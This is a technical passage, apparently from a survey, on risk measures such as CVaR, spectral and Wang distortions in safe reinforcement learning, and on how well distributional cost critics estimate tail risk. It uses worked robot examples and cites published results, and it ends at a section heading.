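- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of a total is at most the sum of the risks of its parts (subadditivity).

Every distortion measure meets the conditions on ordering, fixed costs and doubling. It is subadditive exactly when g is concave, meaning that the slope of g never increases as p rises. This is equivalent to σ never decreasing, so the coherent distortion measures are essentially the spectral ones. The mean, CVaR, the Wang transform, the power distortions with b below 1 and the dual power with an exponent above 1 are all coherent.

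VaR is not subadditive. Suppose a robot faces two independent hazards, each with a 6% chance of costing 100. At α = 0.1, the VaR of each hazard is 0, but the chance that at least one occurs is 11.6%, so the VaR of the total is 100. A designer who checked the VaR of each hazard separately would conclude there was no risk. CVaR is 60 for each hazard and about 104 for the total, which is below the sum of 120. *Every minute counts* (2026), which uses a quantile critic to control a wind farm, prefers CVaR to VaR because CVaR is subadditive.

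VaR can also be lower for the more dangerous policy, as it is with examples A and B at α = 0.01. And it gives little warning during training. In example A at α = 0.1, it stays at 0 until more than 10% of episodes are bad and then jumps to 100.

A VaR constraint is still useful because it requires cost to stay within budget with probability at least 1 − α, which is often how people state a safety requirement. In *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2024) constrain the quantile directly. They estimate its gradient from samples and prove that the method converges.

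McCarthy and colleagues point out that the Gaussian critic's measure, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, is not coherent either. It fails the condition on ordering. A policy that always costs 25 has no spread, so it scores 25. At α = 0.1, a policy that costs 25 half the time and nothing otherwise scores about 34, although it never costs more than the first.

### Prospect theory and a reversed formula

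Cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gambles, uses an S-shaped weighting:

g(p) = pᵇ / (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ)^(1/b)

With b = 0.71, which fits human choices well, this distortion gives about 17 for example A and 36 for example B. It is steep near both 0 and 1, so it is not concave and gives extra weight to the best outcomes as well as the worst. It is hard to see why a safety constraint should give extra weight to the lowest-cost episodes.

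Dabney and colleagues applied this weighting to Atari games when they introduced IQN, but their procedure has the opposite effect. They draw a level uniformly, pass it through the weighting function and take the quantile at the resulting level. The average of these quantiles equals the distorted expectation whose g is the inverse of the weighting function, not the weighting function itself, as they state. The S-shaped function moves most levels towards the middle, so the procedure gives less weight to rare extremes. Applied to cost in the same way, it would give about 5 for example A and 2 for example B, both below the mean.

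*Noise Distribution Decomposition based Multi-Agent Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses the formula to remap levels. For the Wang transform, confusing the two conventions reverses the sign of the shift and turns a cautious agent into a risk-seeking one. Calculating example A by hand is a quick way to catch the mistake.

### Computing the measure from a quantile critic

*DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to compute a distorted value from a quantile critic for reward. The versions for cost are as follows.

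**Resampling** draws p uniformly between 0 and 1 and averages the critic's predictions at level 1 − g⁻¹(p). For the square root, the level is 1 − p². For the Wang transform, this is equivalent to drawing u uniformly and using level Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.75), which raises the median level from 0.5 to 0.77. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same operation as sampling a level u with density g′(1 − u).

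**Reweighting** draws levels u uniformly and multiplies each prediction by g′(1 − u). Ma and colleagues use it for the prospect-theory weighting function, which has no simple inverse.

Resampling and reweighting both give the right answer on average, but reweighting is noisier when most of the cost is in the far tail. For the Wang transform in example B, with a perfect critic and 32 independent random levels, the estimate has a standard deviation of 41 with resampling and 105 with reweighting. For the square-root distortion, the reweighted estimate has infinite variance.

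A critic with N fixed levels needs neither method. Counting down from the top, the i-th prediction should have weight g(i/N) − g((i − 1)/N), and these weights add up to 1. Using the slope of g at each midpoint instead can be inaccurate. With 32 levels and g(u) = √u, it gives the top prediction a weight of 0.125 instead of 0.177, and the weights add up to 0.95.

Any measure that emphasises the tail also magnifies the critic's errors there. If the highest of 32 predictions is too low by 100, the estimated mean falls by 3, the Wang value by 13, the square-root value by 18 and CVaR at α = 0.1 by 31. CVaR falls most because the top 3% of levels make up nearly a third of its tail. For the top thousandth of levels, the square root has the largest weight, at about 3%, compared with about 1% for both CVaR and the Wang transform.

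Keswani and colleagues' bound on CVaR error extends to other spectra σ. The error in the risk is at most the root-mean-square error of the quantiles times the square root of ∫ σ(u)² du. This multiplier is 3.2 for CVaR at α = 0.1 and 1.3 for the Wang transform, even though the Wang weight is unbounded at level 1. For the square-root distortion the multiplier is infinite, so a small average error in the quantiles does not guarantee an accurate risk estimate. No choice of weights can account for a disaster that is missing entirely from the critic's estimated distribution, as happens with a 32-level critic in example B.

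### Evidence from agents without a cost constraint

Ma and colleagues combined SAC with quantile critics for reward and trained the policy to maximise a distorted return. They kept SAC's entropy bonus in a separate distribution, so the distortion applied only to the environment's reward. In their two navigation tasks, an agent had to reach a goal near a circular danger zone. Each step at the centre of the zone had a 10% chance of a large penalty, and the chance fell towards the edge.

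In the simpler task, where the agent was a point mass, the measures mostly performed as expected. The policy trained on CVaR at α = 0.1 had the best average over its worst tenth of episodes, −10.8, compared with −11.3 for the Wang transform and −13.6 for the mean. In the harder task, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk as well as navigate. The table shows the robot's returns, averaged over five seeds with 100 test episodes each.

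| Measure used in training | Mean return | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −442 | −813 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | −427 | −776 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −920 | −1,623 |
| Wang transform, shift 0.75 | −384 | −651 |
| Prospect theory, b = 0.71 | −423 | −779 |

Training a robot on CVaR at α = 0.1, which averages the worst tenth of outcomes, produced the worst result on that same measure. Ma and colleagues explain that CVaR at this level puts too little weight on high rewards, which hinders exploration, and the robot failed to learn the task in the time available. They recommend the Wang transform as a softer measure.

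This result may not carry over fully to constrained learning, where only the cost is distorted. The agent still maximises mean reward, so high rewards keep their full weight. But a CVaR penalty on cost has a similar weakness, since making ordinary episodes safer does not reduce it.

### Spectral constraints with a convergence guarantee

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses a spectral risk measure in the constraint and proves convergence to a globally optimal policy. Earlier guarantees for CVaR constraints, such as that of Chow and colleagues, covered only local optima.

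Their algorithm, SRCPO, first approximates the spectrum by a staircase. A staircase spectrum is a weighted average of the mean and several CVaRs, so the formula for CVaR with a trial threshold ν applies to each step:

ρ(C) = the minimum over ν₁, ν₂, … of w₀ E[C] + Σ wⱼ (νⱼ + (1/αⱼ) E[max(C − νⱼ, 0)])

The weights w add up to 1. Once the thresholds are fixed, the constraint is an ordinary expectation of a function of total cost, and policy-gradient methods can handle it. SRCPO trains a policy that takes the thresholds as input. At the same time, it learns a probability distribution over thresholds, which shifts towards those whose policies earn the most reward within budget. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses staircase spectra and adds a network for each quantile.

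Moghimi and Ku object that learning the thresholds by gradient descent can take a lot of computation. The best threshold for each step is the matching quantile of the cost, and in their own work on reward they compute the equivalent function directly from the predicted distribution. This seems a natural shortcut for a method that already has a quantile critic.

The convergence proof assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and thresholds, and that some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. It also requires the state to include the accumulated cost. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues used neural networks and left the accumulated cost out of the inputs to make the comparison with other algorithms fair, so the guarantee doesn't cover the policies they tested.

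The staircase can also remove the part of the spectrum that matters most for rare events. Kim and colleagues bound the approximation error by the largest possible cost return times σ(1), divided by the number of steps. For the Wang transform, σ(1) is infinite, so the bound is uninformative. (For this reason they don't call the transform a spectral measure, though Moghimi and Ku do.) The five-step version of the Wang transform that Kim and colleagues published, with shift 1, gives 36 for example A, close to the exact value of 39, but 55 for example B, where the exact value is 92.

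In the main experiments, all the algorithms used a CVaR constraint with α = 0.25. On four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and two legged-robot tasks, SRCPO got the highest reward among the algorithms that kept average cost below the limit. WCSAC with a quantile critic got a higher reward in Safety-Gymnasium but exceeded the limit.

In a smaller experiment on PointGoal, Kim and colleagues compared the risk measures themselves by training policies under CVaR, dual-power and Wang constraints. They chose risk levels that gave similar average costs and ran each policy for 500 episodes. The gap between the median cost and the 99th percentile was widest under CVaR. They attribute this to CVaR's flat spectrum, which penalises the very worst outcomes no more than the rest of the tail. This result is the most direct evidence that a rising spectrum shortens the tail of the cost, but it comes from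 one task.

A designer who is unsure which spectrum to use could constrain every spectral measure at once. Each measure is an average of CVaRs at different values of α, so if a policy's CVaR is no higher than that of an acceptable reference distribution at every α, the same is true of every spectral measure. This condition is a form of stochastic dominance, and *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies it to language models trained on human feedback.

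### Optimized certainty equivalents

Another way to generalise CVaR is to distort the costs and leave the probabilities alone. An optimized certainty equivalent, in its version for costs, is

ρ(C) = the minimum over t of t + E[h(C − t)]

where h is a convex penalty function. With h(x) = max(x, 0)/α this is CVaR. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) notes that the family also includes the mean-variance criterion and entropic risk. The latter is (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)], where a larger θ is more cautious.

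At θ = 0.01, entropic risk is about 16 for example A and 540 for example B, so it is far more sensitive to the size of a disaster than the distortion measures are. But it is not coherent, because doubling the costs in example A roughly triples the risk, from 16 to 49. The choice of θ therefore depends on the units of cost.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses these measures in both the objective and the constraints. For a fixed t, the problem becomes ordinary constrained reinforcement learning with altered rewards, so any standard algorithm can solve it without a distributional critic. An outer loop adjusts t and the safety multiplier.

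They prove that the Lagrangian form has the same solution as the original problem if, for every t in some neighborhood of the optimal t, some policy strictly satisfies the constraints. They also prove that the outer loop converges to an approximately stationary point, which need not be a global optimum. The method is slow because each iteration of the loop requires a nearly optimal policy for the current t and multiplier.

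Their measure applies to the cost of individual steps, pooled over time and episodes, which limits what it can control. In the velocity tasks, a CVaR constraint limits the robot's average speed over its fastest steps, and the learned t settled near the matching quantile of speed. But in the navigation tasks, each step costs either 0 or 1. The CVaR of such a cost depends only on the fraction of unsafe steps, so the constraint is a stricter limit on the mean. With episodes of 1,000 steps, A and B both have 1% unsafe steps, so any risk measure applied to single steps would give them the same value.

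On four navigation tasks with the Point robot, Lee and colleagues report zero cost over the last ten evaluation episodes, while an unconstrained agent had mean costs between 38 and 207. Reward rose on the Push task but fell on the other three, from 24.3 to 2.6 on Button. Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence about the tail, since a policy that fails in one episode out of ten would still complete ten in a row without a violation about 35% of the time.

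## Which tail the constraint controls

WCSAC limits the CVaR of discounted future cost, averaged over states in the replay buffer. A designer usually cares about the CVaR of cost over whole episodes. The two can differ widely even if the critic predicts every distribution perfectly. To get from "the critic's CVaR is within budget" to "the worst episodes are within budget", we need four assumptions:

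- The cost still to come from a state has the same tail as the cost of an episode.
- A limit that holds on average over stored states also holds for the states that lead to bad episodes.
- A discounted cost within a discounted budget means an episodic cost within the episodic budget.
- Lowering the CVaR at each state lowers the CVaR of the whole episode.

None of these holds in general, and the errors can make the constraint too loose or too strict.

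### Cost to come and cost of an episode

The critic's estimate Γ(s, a, α) is closest to the CVaR of episodic cost at the first step of an episode, because no cost has accumulated yet. But even then the estimate is conditioned on the starting state and first action, both of which are random.

Suppose a robot faces one of two equally likely layouts, and the CVaR budget is 25 at α = 0.1. In the first layout, every episode has a cost of 25. In the second, 1% of episodes have a cost of 250 and the rest have none. The CVaR is 25 in each layout, so both meet the budget. Across both layouts, the worst tenth of episodes is made up of the 0.5% of all episodes with a cost of 250 and 9.5% with a cost of 25, and their average cost is about 36. The episodic CVaR is therefore 45% over budget, even though the critic is accurate and the constraint holds at every start state.

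Later in the episode, the critic's prediction also doesn't account for cost already incurred. A robot that has used 24 of its cost limit of 25 gets the same prediction as one that has used none, if their sensor readings are the same. Tetteh and Fleming therefore treat the critic's discounted cost-to-go and the CVaR of complete episodes as related but not interchangeable.

### A limit at every step, enforced on average

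Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if Γ is within budget at every step. In one respect this is stricter than an episodic constraint, because a single state that the robot almost never reaches can violate it. However, the multiplier does not enforce this definition, because its loss averages Γ over the replay buffer, where low values elsewhere can offset a large excess in a few states.

Suppose the layout in example A determines the episode's cost, which is 0 for nine layouts in ten and 100 for the tenth. A good critic can distinguish the layouts, so it predicts a CVaR of either 0 or 100 at the start. The average over starts is 10, the same as the mean cost. With a budget of 25, the multiplier falls even though the true episodic CVaR is 100. The better the state predicts the outcome, the closer the averaged CVaR is to the mean cost.

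If we average over starting states and don't discount cost, the averaged CVaR is never above the episodic one. CVaR is a minimum over a threshold ν. The episodic CVaR uses one ν for all episodes, while the averaged CVaR uses the best ν for each starting state, which cannot give a higher value.

In the longer version of their paper, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their original problem measures cost from the starting state, but they defend using buffer states instead. They argue that the switch is valid when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because every visited state can then count as a new start. They add that the buffer comes to resemble the current policy's experience over time, and that the method works well in practice even when these conditions don't hold.

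The argument is sound for the mean. If 25 units of cost are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the undiscounted cost still to come averages about 12.5 over the episode, so comparing this average with 25 to update the multiplier would allow twice the intended cost. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate mostly covers the next hundred steps or so, and most states have at least that many steps left. The discounted cost therefore averages about 2.25, close to its value of 2.5 at the start. But the argument does not resolve the example with ten layouts, where the averaging itself removes the tail.

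### The discounted budget

WCSAC converts an episodic budget of 25 over 1,000 steps to a discounted budget of 2.5, which is correct at the start of an episode if cost arrives evenly. A run of 25 unsafe steps has a discounted value of about 22 when it begins, 8 when it is 100 steps away, and 0.15 when it is 500 steps away. The same run therefore breaks the limit only once it is less than about 217 steps away.

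Yang and colleagues expect the conversion to be roughly right even for uneven costs, because the algorithm considers the discounted cost from every stored state. We can check this for the mean. A cost of 1 adds 1 to the prediction at the step where it occurs, 0.99 at the step before, and so on, for a total of nearly 100 unless the cost comes early in the episode. Averaged over 1,000 steps, each unit of cost contributes about 0.1, so 25 units contribute about 2.5 whether or not they come in a row. A unit at the fiftieth step contributes only about 40% as much as a later one.

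Dividing the budget by the same factor as the mean does not preserve a constraint on the tail. Suppose each step is unsafe with probability 0.015, independently of the others. Episodic cost then has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3.8, and the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of about 22 at α = 0.1, within the budget of 25. The discounted cost has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.86, which gives a CVaR of about 3.0, over the budget of 2.5. Discounting divides the mean by 10 but the standard deviation by only 4.5, because random variation averages out less over a shorter horizon. The multiplier would therefore keep rising even though the policy already meets the episodic constraint.

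Discounting also understates the difference between short and long runs of unsafe steps. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted cost can't exceed 100. Measured from the first unsafe step, a run of 100 steps at the maximum cost has a discounted cost of about 63, and a run of 1,000 has a discounted cost of about 100, so a tenfold difference in length becomes a 1.6-fold difference in cost. This matters in navigation, where Tetteh and Fleming's plots of cumulative cost over 40 episodes per task show that violations in the most costly episodes occurred over substantial parts of the episode.

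A discount factor closer to 1 helps with long disasters but makes averaging over the buffer harder to justify. At γ = 0.999, the converted budget is 15.8. If the critic's estimates exclude costs after the episode ends, an evenly spread cost of 25 averages only 9.2 over the buffer, so the constraint would permit about 1.7 times the intended mean cost.

### Static and nested risk

Even without discounting and with a fixed starting state, choosing the action with the lowest CVaR at each state can fail to minimise the CVaR of the total cost.

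A delivery robot crosses a yard and then a building. Crossing the yard incurs a cost of 50 with probability 0.05 and no cost otherwise. In the building, the robot can take a detour, which always incurs a cost of 10, or a shortcut, which incurs a cost of 30 with probability 0.2 and no cost otherwise. At α = 0.1, the CVaR from inside the building is 10 for the detour and 30 for the shortcut, so an agent that considers only the current state takes the detour.

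| Policy in the building | Mean cost | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the detour | 12.5 | 35 | 35 |
| Always the short cut | 8.5 | 43 | 55 |
| Short cut only after a costly yard | 12.3 | 33 | 45 |

Static CVaR is the CVaR of an episode's total cost, so it is the measure that a limit on the worst episodes refers to. The best policy by this measure takes the short cut only if the yard was costly. Once the robot has incurred a cost of 50, the episode is in the worst tenth whatever happens next, so only the average cost of the second leg matters, and the short cut has the lower average, 6. If the yard cost nothing, taking the short cut would add episodes costing 30 to the other half of the worst tenth.

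*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes this as a shift in α during the episode. The paper calls the static approach "precommitted" because the agent must keep the risk preference it started with. In the yard example, α moves from 0.1 to 1 if the yard incurs a cost, and to about 0.05 if it doesn't. If the robot instead reset α to 0.1 in the building and replanned, it would abandon its original plan and take the detour. This conflict between the original plan and the later choice is called time inconsistency.

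Nested CVaR avoids the conflict by applying CVaR at every stage to the CVaR of the next stage. According to *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), nested measures are time-consistent and have Bellman equations, while static ones are often easier to interpret. A designer might also prefer nested risk on principle, since it doesn't encourage a robot to take more risk after bad luck. But nested CVaR no longer measures the worst tenth of episodes. If an accident requires two failures in succession, each with probability 0.2, it happens 4% of the time. For an accident costing 1, the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.4, but the nested CVaR is 1, as if the accident were certain. Nested CVaR can also be too low, as in the earlier example with two layouts, where it is 25 and the static CVaR is 36.

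WCSAC's policy loss applies the same α at each state to the full distribution of future cost. This differs from both measures, and *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls it "fixed" CVaR.

### Lim and Malik's result

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, studied this fixed rule in agents that learn the distribution of reward and choose the action with the best CVaR at each state, as Dabney and colleagues did with IQN. They proved that such an agent does not, in general, converge to either the best static policy or the best nested one.

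One of their counterexamples, restated for cost, has a robot make two crossings. Each has an independent 20% chance of costing 1, but the robot can replace the second with a certain cost of 0.99. At α = 0.1 the second crossing has a CVaR of 1, so the fixed rule chooses the certain cost, and the worst tenth of totals average 1.99. If the robot makes both crossings, the total is 2 only 4% of the time, and the CVaR is 1.4. This better policy makes the second crossing whatever happened at the first, so the fixed rule's failure isn't just a lack of memory. The rule also doesn't account for how rarely both crossings incur a cost.

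Their remedy tracks a threshold during the episode. Translated to cost, it works as follows:

1. At the start, choose the action with the lowest CVaR and set ν to the VaR of its predicted cost.
2. After each step, replace ν with (ν − c)/γ, where c is the cost just incurred.
3. Choose the next action to minimise the expected overshoot, E[max(C − ν, 0)].

In the yard example, the best policy has a VaR of 10, so ν starts at 10. After a free yard, ν is still 10. The detour then has no overshoot and the short cut has an expected overshoot of 4, so the robot takes the detour. After a costly yard, ν is −40. The expected overshoot is then 50 for the detour and 46 for the short cut, so the robot takes the short cut. These choices match the best policy in the table.

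Sources disagree about how an agent should respond to good luck. Lim and Malik write that an agent that has already collected plenty of reward can take more risk, while Moghimi and Ku describe an agent that becomes more cautious after a favourable run. Both can happen. In the example, the robot must be more careful when the yard has cost nothing. But if the yard cost 50 in 10% of episodes instead of 5%, those episodes would fill the worst tenth, and the robot could take the short cut when the yard had cost nothing without raising the CVaR.

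Lim and Malik compared the two rules on a task with three successive choices between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Choosing the riskier reward at all three steps is best when α is above about 0.63, but the fixed rule switches to the safer one at the last step whenever α is below 0.83. The threshold rule also did better in option trading, where they tested policies for ten stocks on prices from 2016 to 2019. On the Atari game Asterix, with three training runs and α = 0.25, the fixed rule had a lower mean and CVaR than ignoring risk.

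The theory behind the remedy is less complete. Lim and Malik keep one distribution for each state and action, regardless of the threshold, and justify this only where some optimal policy depends on the current state alone. They leave open whether the method converges. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects to this and points out that the threshold comes from the learned distribution, so errors in the critic affect the choice of policy.

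### Adding spent cost to the state

A more thorough solution gives the policy and the critic the threshold, or the cost spent so far, as part of the state. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that this is enough for an optimal static-CVaR policy. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) identifies two practical problems with Bäuerle and Ott's formulation. The agent gets no learning signal until the end of the episode, and if the value function has to stay bounded, the only solution to the Bellman equation is zero everywhere, so it can't be used to choose between actions.

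Muni and colleagues fix both problems by assigning each step the overshoot it adds. For cost, this is max(c − ν, 0) − max(−ν, 0). In the yard example, a costly yard adds 40 immediately, and the building then adds 10 for the detour or an average of 6 for the short cut. They prove that repeated Bellman updates converge to the right values from any bounded starting point. Their algorithms divide the threshold into a grid and learn policies for every risk level in one run.

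Moghimi and Ku extend the idea to actor-critic methods and to spectral risk measures in general, building on a value-based algorithm from their earlier paper, *Beyond CVaR* (2025). They add the discounted reward so far and the current discount weight γᵗ to the state, so the critic can convert any future return into the total return measured from the start. An outer loop updates the risk function from the critic's distribution at the initial state, while an inner loop trains the policy.

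In a simulated trading task with α = 0.2, one of their algorithms matched the CVaR of DSAC, a fixed-rule method, and earned a higher mean return. In a closer comparison, where only the way the algorithm applied the risk measure differed, the fixed rule was again more conservative. But these agents have no separate cost constraint. SRCPO has one, but the tested version's state did not include accumulated cost.

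In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to safety budgets without a distributional critic. The state includes the exact cost accumulated so far, and the agent loses λ units of reward for each unit of cost over the budget. They prove that, for any positive λ, the optimal policy also maximises reward under some limit b on the expected overshoot, and that b shrinks towards zero as λ grows.

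They call this a CVaR constraint. It isn't quite one, but it does bound the CVaR. Setting ν = d in the threshold formula shows that CVaR(α) is at most d + b/α, where b is the limit on expected overshoot. Limiting the expected overshoot to 0.5 therefore keeps the CVaR at α = 0.1 at most 5 above the budget d. To cancel discounting, Jiang and colleagues divide the penalty by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies the penalty by about 23,000 near the end of a 1,000-step episode, which would be hard for a neural network to learn from.

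*Saute RL* (2022) instead tracks the remaining budget and reshapes the reward so that the agent has to keep that budget from going negative. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) updates the remaining budget with the same rule as Lim and Malik's threshold. This approach aims to keep every episode within budget, which is stricter than a CVaR limit. Tetteh and Fleming tried four versions on PointGoal1, replacing the reward with a penalty once the budget ran out. None of the policies was tail-safe; knowing the remaining budget doesn't help an agent that hasn't found a safe way to do the task.

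### Measured costs for the multiplier

A simpler change is to keep using the critic to train the policy but update the multiplier from the costs of real episodes, as Safe Langevin SAC does. Keswani and colleagues chose this so that errors in the critic would not affect the multiplier. It also removes three of the mismatches above from the multiplier's update, because measured episodic costs reflect the random start, include all costs incurred during the episode, and need no discounted budget. In the example with ten layouts, the measured CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, so the multiplier rises as it should.

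The measurement also has weaknesses, because it describes recent policies, which may differ from the current one, and because a short window contains few bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming's related design pairs a mean-cost critic with a tail measured over the last ten episodes, so the worst tenth is a single episode. In example A, about a third of ten-episode windows would contain no bad episode.

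The policy still learns which actions are dangerous from the critic's discounted, state-by-state CVaR. A larger multiplier gives that signal more weight, even if it favors the wrong actions. Suppose the budget in the yard example is 34. A policy with a CVaR of 33 exists, but as the multiplier grows, the agent learns to always take the detour, which has a CVaR of 35. The measured CVaR stays over budget, so the multiplier rises without bound.

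Tetteh and Fleming tested this combination in nine training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. A critic with 32 quantiles set the penalty on the policy, the measured CVaR at α = 0.1 drove the multiplier, and a quarter of each training batch came from the highest-cost stored steps. As the penalty grew, reward fell towards zero, but the tail stayed over budget. On PointButton1, the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420, against a budget of 25. The mismatch between state-level and episodic CVaR may have contributed, but it is probably not the whole cause, because policies that received their remaining budget as an input also failed on PointGoal1. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, which would make it hard for any cost penalty to discourage contact with hazards without also discouraging the task.

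## How well learned tails match real ones

The mismatches in the last section would arise even with a perfect cost critic, and trained critics are far from perfect. Proofs that quantile critics are accurate mostly cover a fixed policy in a small problem. Tests on trained neural networks have found that predicted spreads had little relation to real outcomes. But those tests used reward critics, and the games the agents played explain part of the result.

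### Four sources of error

A critic may be unable to represent the true distribution. One with 32 equally weighted quantiles, for instance, cannot represent the one-in-a-hundred disaster in example B. For more ordinary distributions this error is small. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) trained critics directly on samples from a known two-peaked distribution, without bootstrapping. The root-mean-square error of an IQN's quantiles was 0.17, about 6% of the distribution's standard deviation.

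Bootstrapping can make a critic's predictions wrong even when the critic could represent accurate ones. Suppose each step independently costs 1 with probability 0.4, and γ = 0.9. The cost return has a mean of 4 and quartiles of roughly 3.2 and 4.8. A critic with two quantile levels, 1/4 and 3/4, could store those quartiles, but bootstrapping moves its predictions to 0 and 1 instead. If those are the predictions at the next state, the targets are 0 or 0.9 after a step with no cost (probability 0.3 each) and 1 or 1.9 after a step with a cost (probability 0.2 each). The 1/4 quantile of these targets is 0 and the 3/4 quantile is 1, so the update leaves the predictions unchanged. The critic's mean is 0.5 instead of 4, and more data won't correct it. With four levels, the predictions settle at 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, which gives a mean of only 1.4.

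Finite data adds sampling error, especially in the tail.

The last source of error is the training process. The true cost distribution changes whenever the policy does, but the critic learns from predictions and stored data that partly describe older policies. A neural network also shares its weights across states, so correcting an error in one state can create one in another. Groom and colleagues point out that the usual convergence argument does not hold in general once the policy improves along with the critic.

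### What the proofs cover

Most of the theory concerns quantile temporal-difference learning, a simple form of the quantile critic's update with a separate set of predictions for every state. For a fixed policy, one exact distributional Bellman update multiplies the largest gap between two candidate sets of quantiles by at most γ, and reducing the result to N quantiles does not widen the gap. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) explains that repeated updates therefore converge to a single fixed point. Rowland and colleagues proved in 2023 that the sample-based version also converges. As the two-level example shows, the limit need not be the true distribution.

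Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, describes these fixed points as non-unique. Prasad and Cheng and Zhang can both be right, though they appear to conflict, because Cheng and Zhang always take the smallest value that qualifies as a quantile. The quantile loss doesn't single out that value. It is flat wherever the distribution has a gap, as at level 0.9 in example A, so training can settle anywhere in the gap.

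Quantiles are also hard to estimate in regions with few or no outcomes. With n samples, the estimated probability of staying below the u-quantile has a standard error of √(u(1 − u)/n). Dividing this by the density at the quantile (the share of outcomes per unit of cost) gives the standard error of the quantile itself. With 1,000 samples and u = 0.95, the standard error in probability is about 0.007. The quantile's standard error is then about 0.7 if 1% of outcomes fall in each unit of cost near it, but about 14 if only 0.05% do.

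In example A the density between 0 and 100 is zero. Among 1,000 episodes, the number of bad ones is about as likely to be above 100 as below it, so the estimated 0.9-quantile is 0 about half the time and 100 the other half, and more episodes would not help. The estimate of CVaR at α = 0.1 is much steadier because it averages over the whole tail. With the same 1,000 episodes, it is off by about 4 on average, against a true value of 100.

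Two recent papers analyze how much this averaging helps a bootstrapped critic. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with N levels and n samples for each state and action, the largest error in any quantile shrinks like √(N/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Keeping that bound fixed with four times as many levels would take four times as much data. Cheng and Zhang then showed that the factor N is unnecessary if the density of the one-step reward never drops below a positive minimum. If the density fades to zero at the ends of its range, the root-mean-square error over all quantiles still shrinks like 1/√n regardless of N. The largest error can still grow with √N, however, and they constructed a two-state problem in which no estimator can do much better.

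Keswani and colleagues bound the CVaR error by the root-mean-square quantile error divided by √α. With n samples, the part of the CVaR error that comes from finite data is therefore at most a constant divided by √(αn), regardless of the number of quantile levels. Moving from the worst tenth of outcomes to the worst hundredth needs ten times as much data for the same bound.

Both papers require demanding conditions, including a fixed policy, finitely many states and actions, and a simulator that supplies n fresh samples for every state-action pair. The one-step reward must also have a continuous density, whereas the safety cost of a benchmark step is usually exactly 0 or 1. The error in question is the distance to the fixed point. The distance from the fixed point to the true distribution is an additional error, which Cheng, Peng and Zhang bound separately.

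They also derive confidence intervals for averages of smooth functions of the return. These intervals treat the estimates as approximately normal, and the bound on the error of that approximation is proportional to N^(13/4)/n^(1/4), again ignoring logarithmic factors. With 32 levels and a constant of 1, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds 32¹³, or about 4 × 10¹⁹. The intervals may well work with far less data, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

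### Restarting the game 2,000 times

No proof covers a neural-network critic with a changing policy, so its predictions have to be checked against actual outcomes. Prasad did this for 33 agents on simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Fifteen agents used QR-DQN with 51 quantiles, nine used C51 and nine used IQN. The games include some randomness, such as sometimes repeating the previous action instead of the one the agent chose.

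The audit checks whether a critic is right about the difference in risk between two actions. It uses the excess Wasserstein gap, which is the average distance between two quantile functions minus the difference between their means. Suppose one action always returns 6 and another returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second is 6 worse in the lower half of outcomes and 4 better in the upper half, so the average distance is 5. The means differ by 1, so the excess gap is 4. If the second action returned 3 or 5 instead, it would be worse in both halves. The average distance and the difference in means would both be 2, so the excess gap would be 0.

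If the excess gap is zero, one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, so ranking by mean or by CVaR gives the same choice. If the gap is positive, the choice can depend on how much the agent cares about risk.

For each agent, the audit works as follows:

1. Run the trained agent and collect 2,000 distinct states. In each, find the two actions with the highest predicted mean.
2. Rank the states by the excess gap between the predicted distributions of those actions. Choose 49 states, seven from each of seven bands of the ranking.
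3. For each state and each of the two actions, restart the game from saved snapshots 2,000 times. Force the action, then follow the agent's normal policy until the game ends or 1,000 steps have passed.
4. Compute the excess gap between the real returns and compare it with the prediction.

Prasad counts a predicted gap as refuted if it is larger than the real gap could plausibly be, given the sampling error in the rollouts. A gap counts as confirmed if the rollouts show a larger difference between the two actions than between two random halves of the rollouts for one action. Both tests correct for testing many states at once.

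Two earlier versions of the audit had errors that could easily recur with cost critics. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart produced the same future and all predicted risk looked false. The second used only 200 rollouts, and at that sample size two samples from the same distribution had an average excess gap of about 0.07. A fixed threshold of 0.05 therefore "confirmed" two-thirds of the predictions because of noise alone.

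### Mostly false alarms

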